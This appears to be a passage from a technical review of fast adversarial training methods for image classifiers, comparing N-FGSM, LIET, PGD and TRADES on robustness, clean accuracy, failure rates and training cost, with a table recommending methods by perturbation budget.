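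The 2016 ImageNet result doesn't belong in this comparison. That network lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy because it gained almost no real robustness, and its accuracy was 3.0% under an iterative attack at 8 levels. It is more like the collapsed plain-FGSM network from the LIET experiments, which had about 2 points less clean accuracy than an undefended network and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 better shows how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness on ImageNet. It withstood a long iterative attack far better, and its clean accuracy was 15.7 points below that of ordinary training.

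### Choosing a method

The recommendations below assume small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 unless the table says otherwise. Times are relative to N-FGSM.

| Situation | Choice | Time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4 to 6 | N-FGSM | 1 | Slightly less robust than PGD |
| Budget of 8, little compute | N-FGSM | 1 | 1 to 3 points less robust than averaged PGD |
| Budget of 8, some extra compute | LIET | 1.1 to 1.4 | Lower clean accuracy on harder datasets |
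| Budget of 8, ample compute | PGD with weight averaging | 3.4 to 3.6 | Training time |
| Budget of 8, unfamiliar kind of data | Two-step PGD | About 1.5 | Less robust than ten-step PGD |
| Budget of 16 | PGD with weight averaging | About 5 | Training time |

When the perturbation budget is 16 levels and there isn't enough compute for PGD, N-FGSM is better if clean accuracy matters more and LIET is better if robustness does, preferably with a wide network. If the expected attacks are only slightly stronger than 8 levels, it is worth testing a network trained at 8 before raising the training budget. Zhao and colleagues tested such a network, trained with an earlier fast method called TDAT, against 12-level attacks. It had 27.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.6% clean accuracy.

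*SORA*'s tests on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, support using two-step PGD on unfamiliar data. N-FGSM nearly always lost most of its robustness there, while two-step PGD scored between 38.7% and 43.5% under AutoAttack on four convolutional networks, with a spread of about one point or less on each. In a single run on a small vision transformer, two-step PGD scored 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for the *SORA* method and 7.5% for N-FGSM. Ten-step PGD did better than two-step PGD on the convolutional networks, at 47.0% to 50.7%. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM was as robust as ten-step PGD on most networks, so the subject of the images doesn't predict which method will work.

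More attack steps don't guarantee successful training either. TRADES, with ten steps, ended at exactly 18.64% accuracy on both clean and attacked PathMNIST images in all three ResNet-18 runs, which is what we would expect if the network predicted the same class for every image.

Whether a developer can tolerate failed runs can matter more than how long each run takes. If a method fails with probability p and the developer starts again after each failure, it takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average to get a usable network. At a failure rate of two-thirds, as in *SORA*'s random-start runs on ResNet-18, the average is three runs. At the benchmark's speeds, three runs would take about 5,700 seconds, nearly three times as long as one successful N-FGSM run and not much less than averaged PGD. A developer who has time for only one run, or who retrains automatically with nobody checking the result, should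 use PGD.
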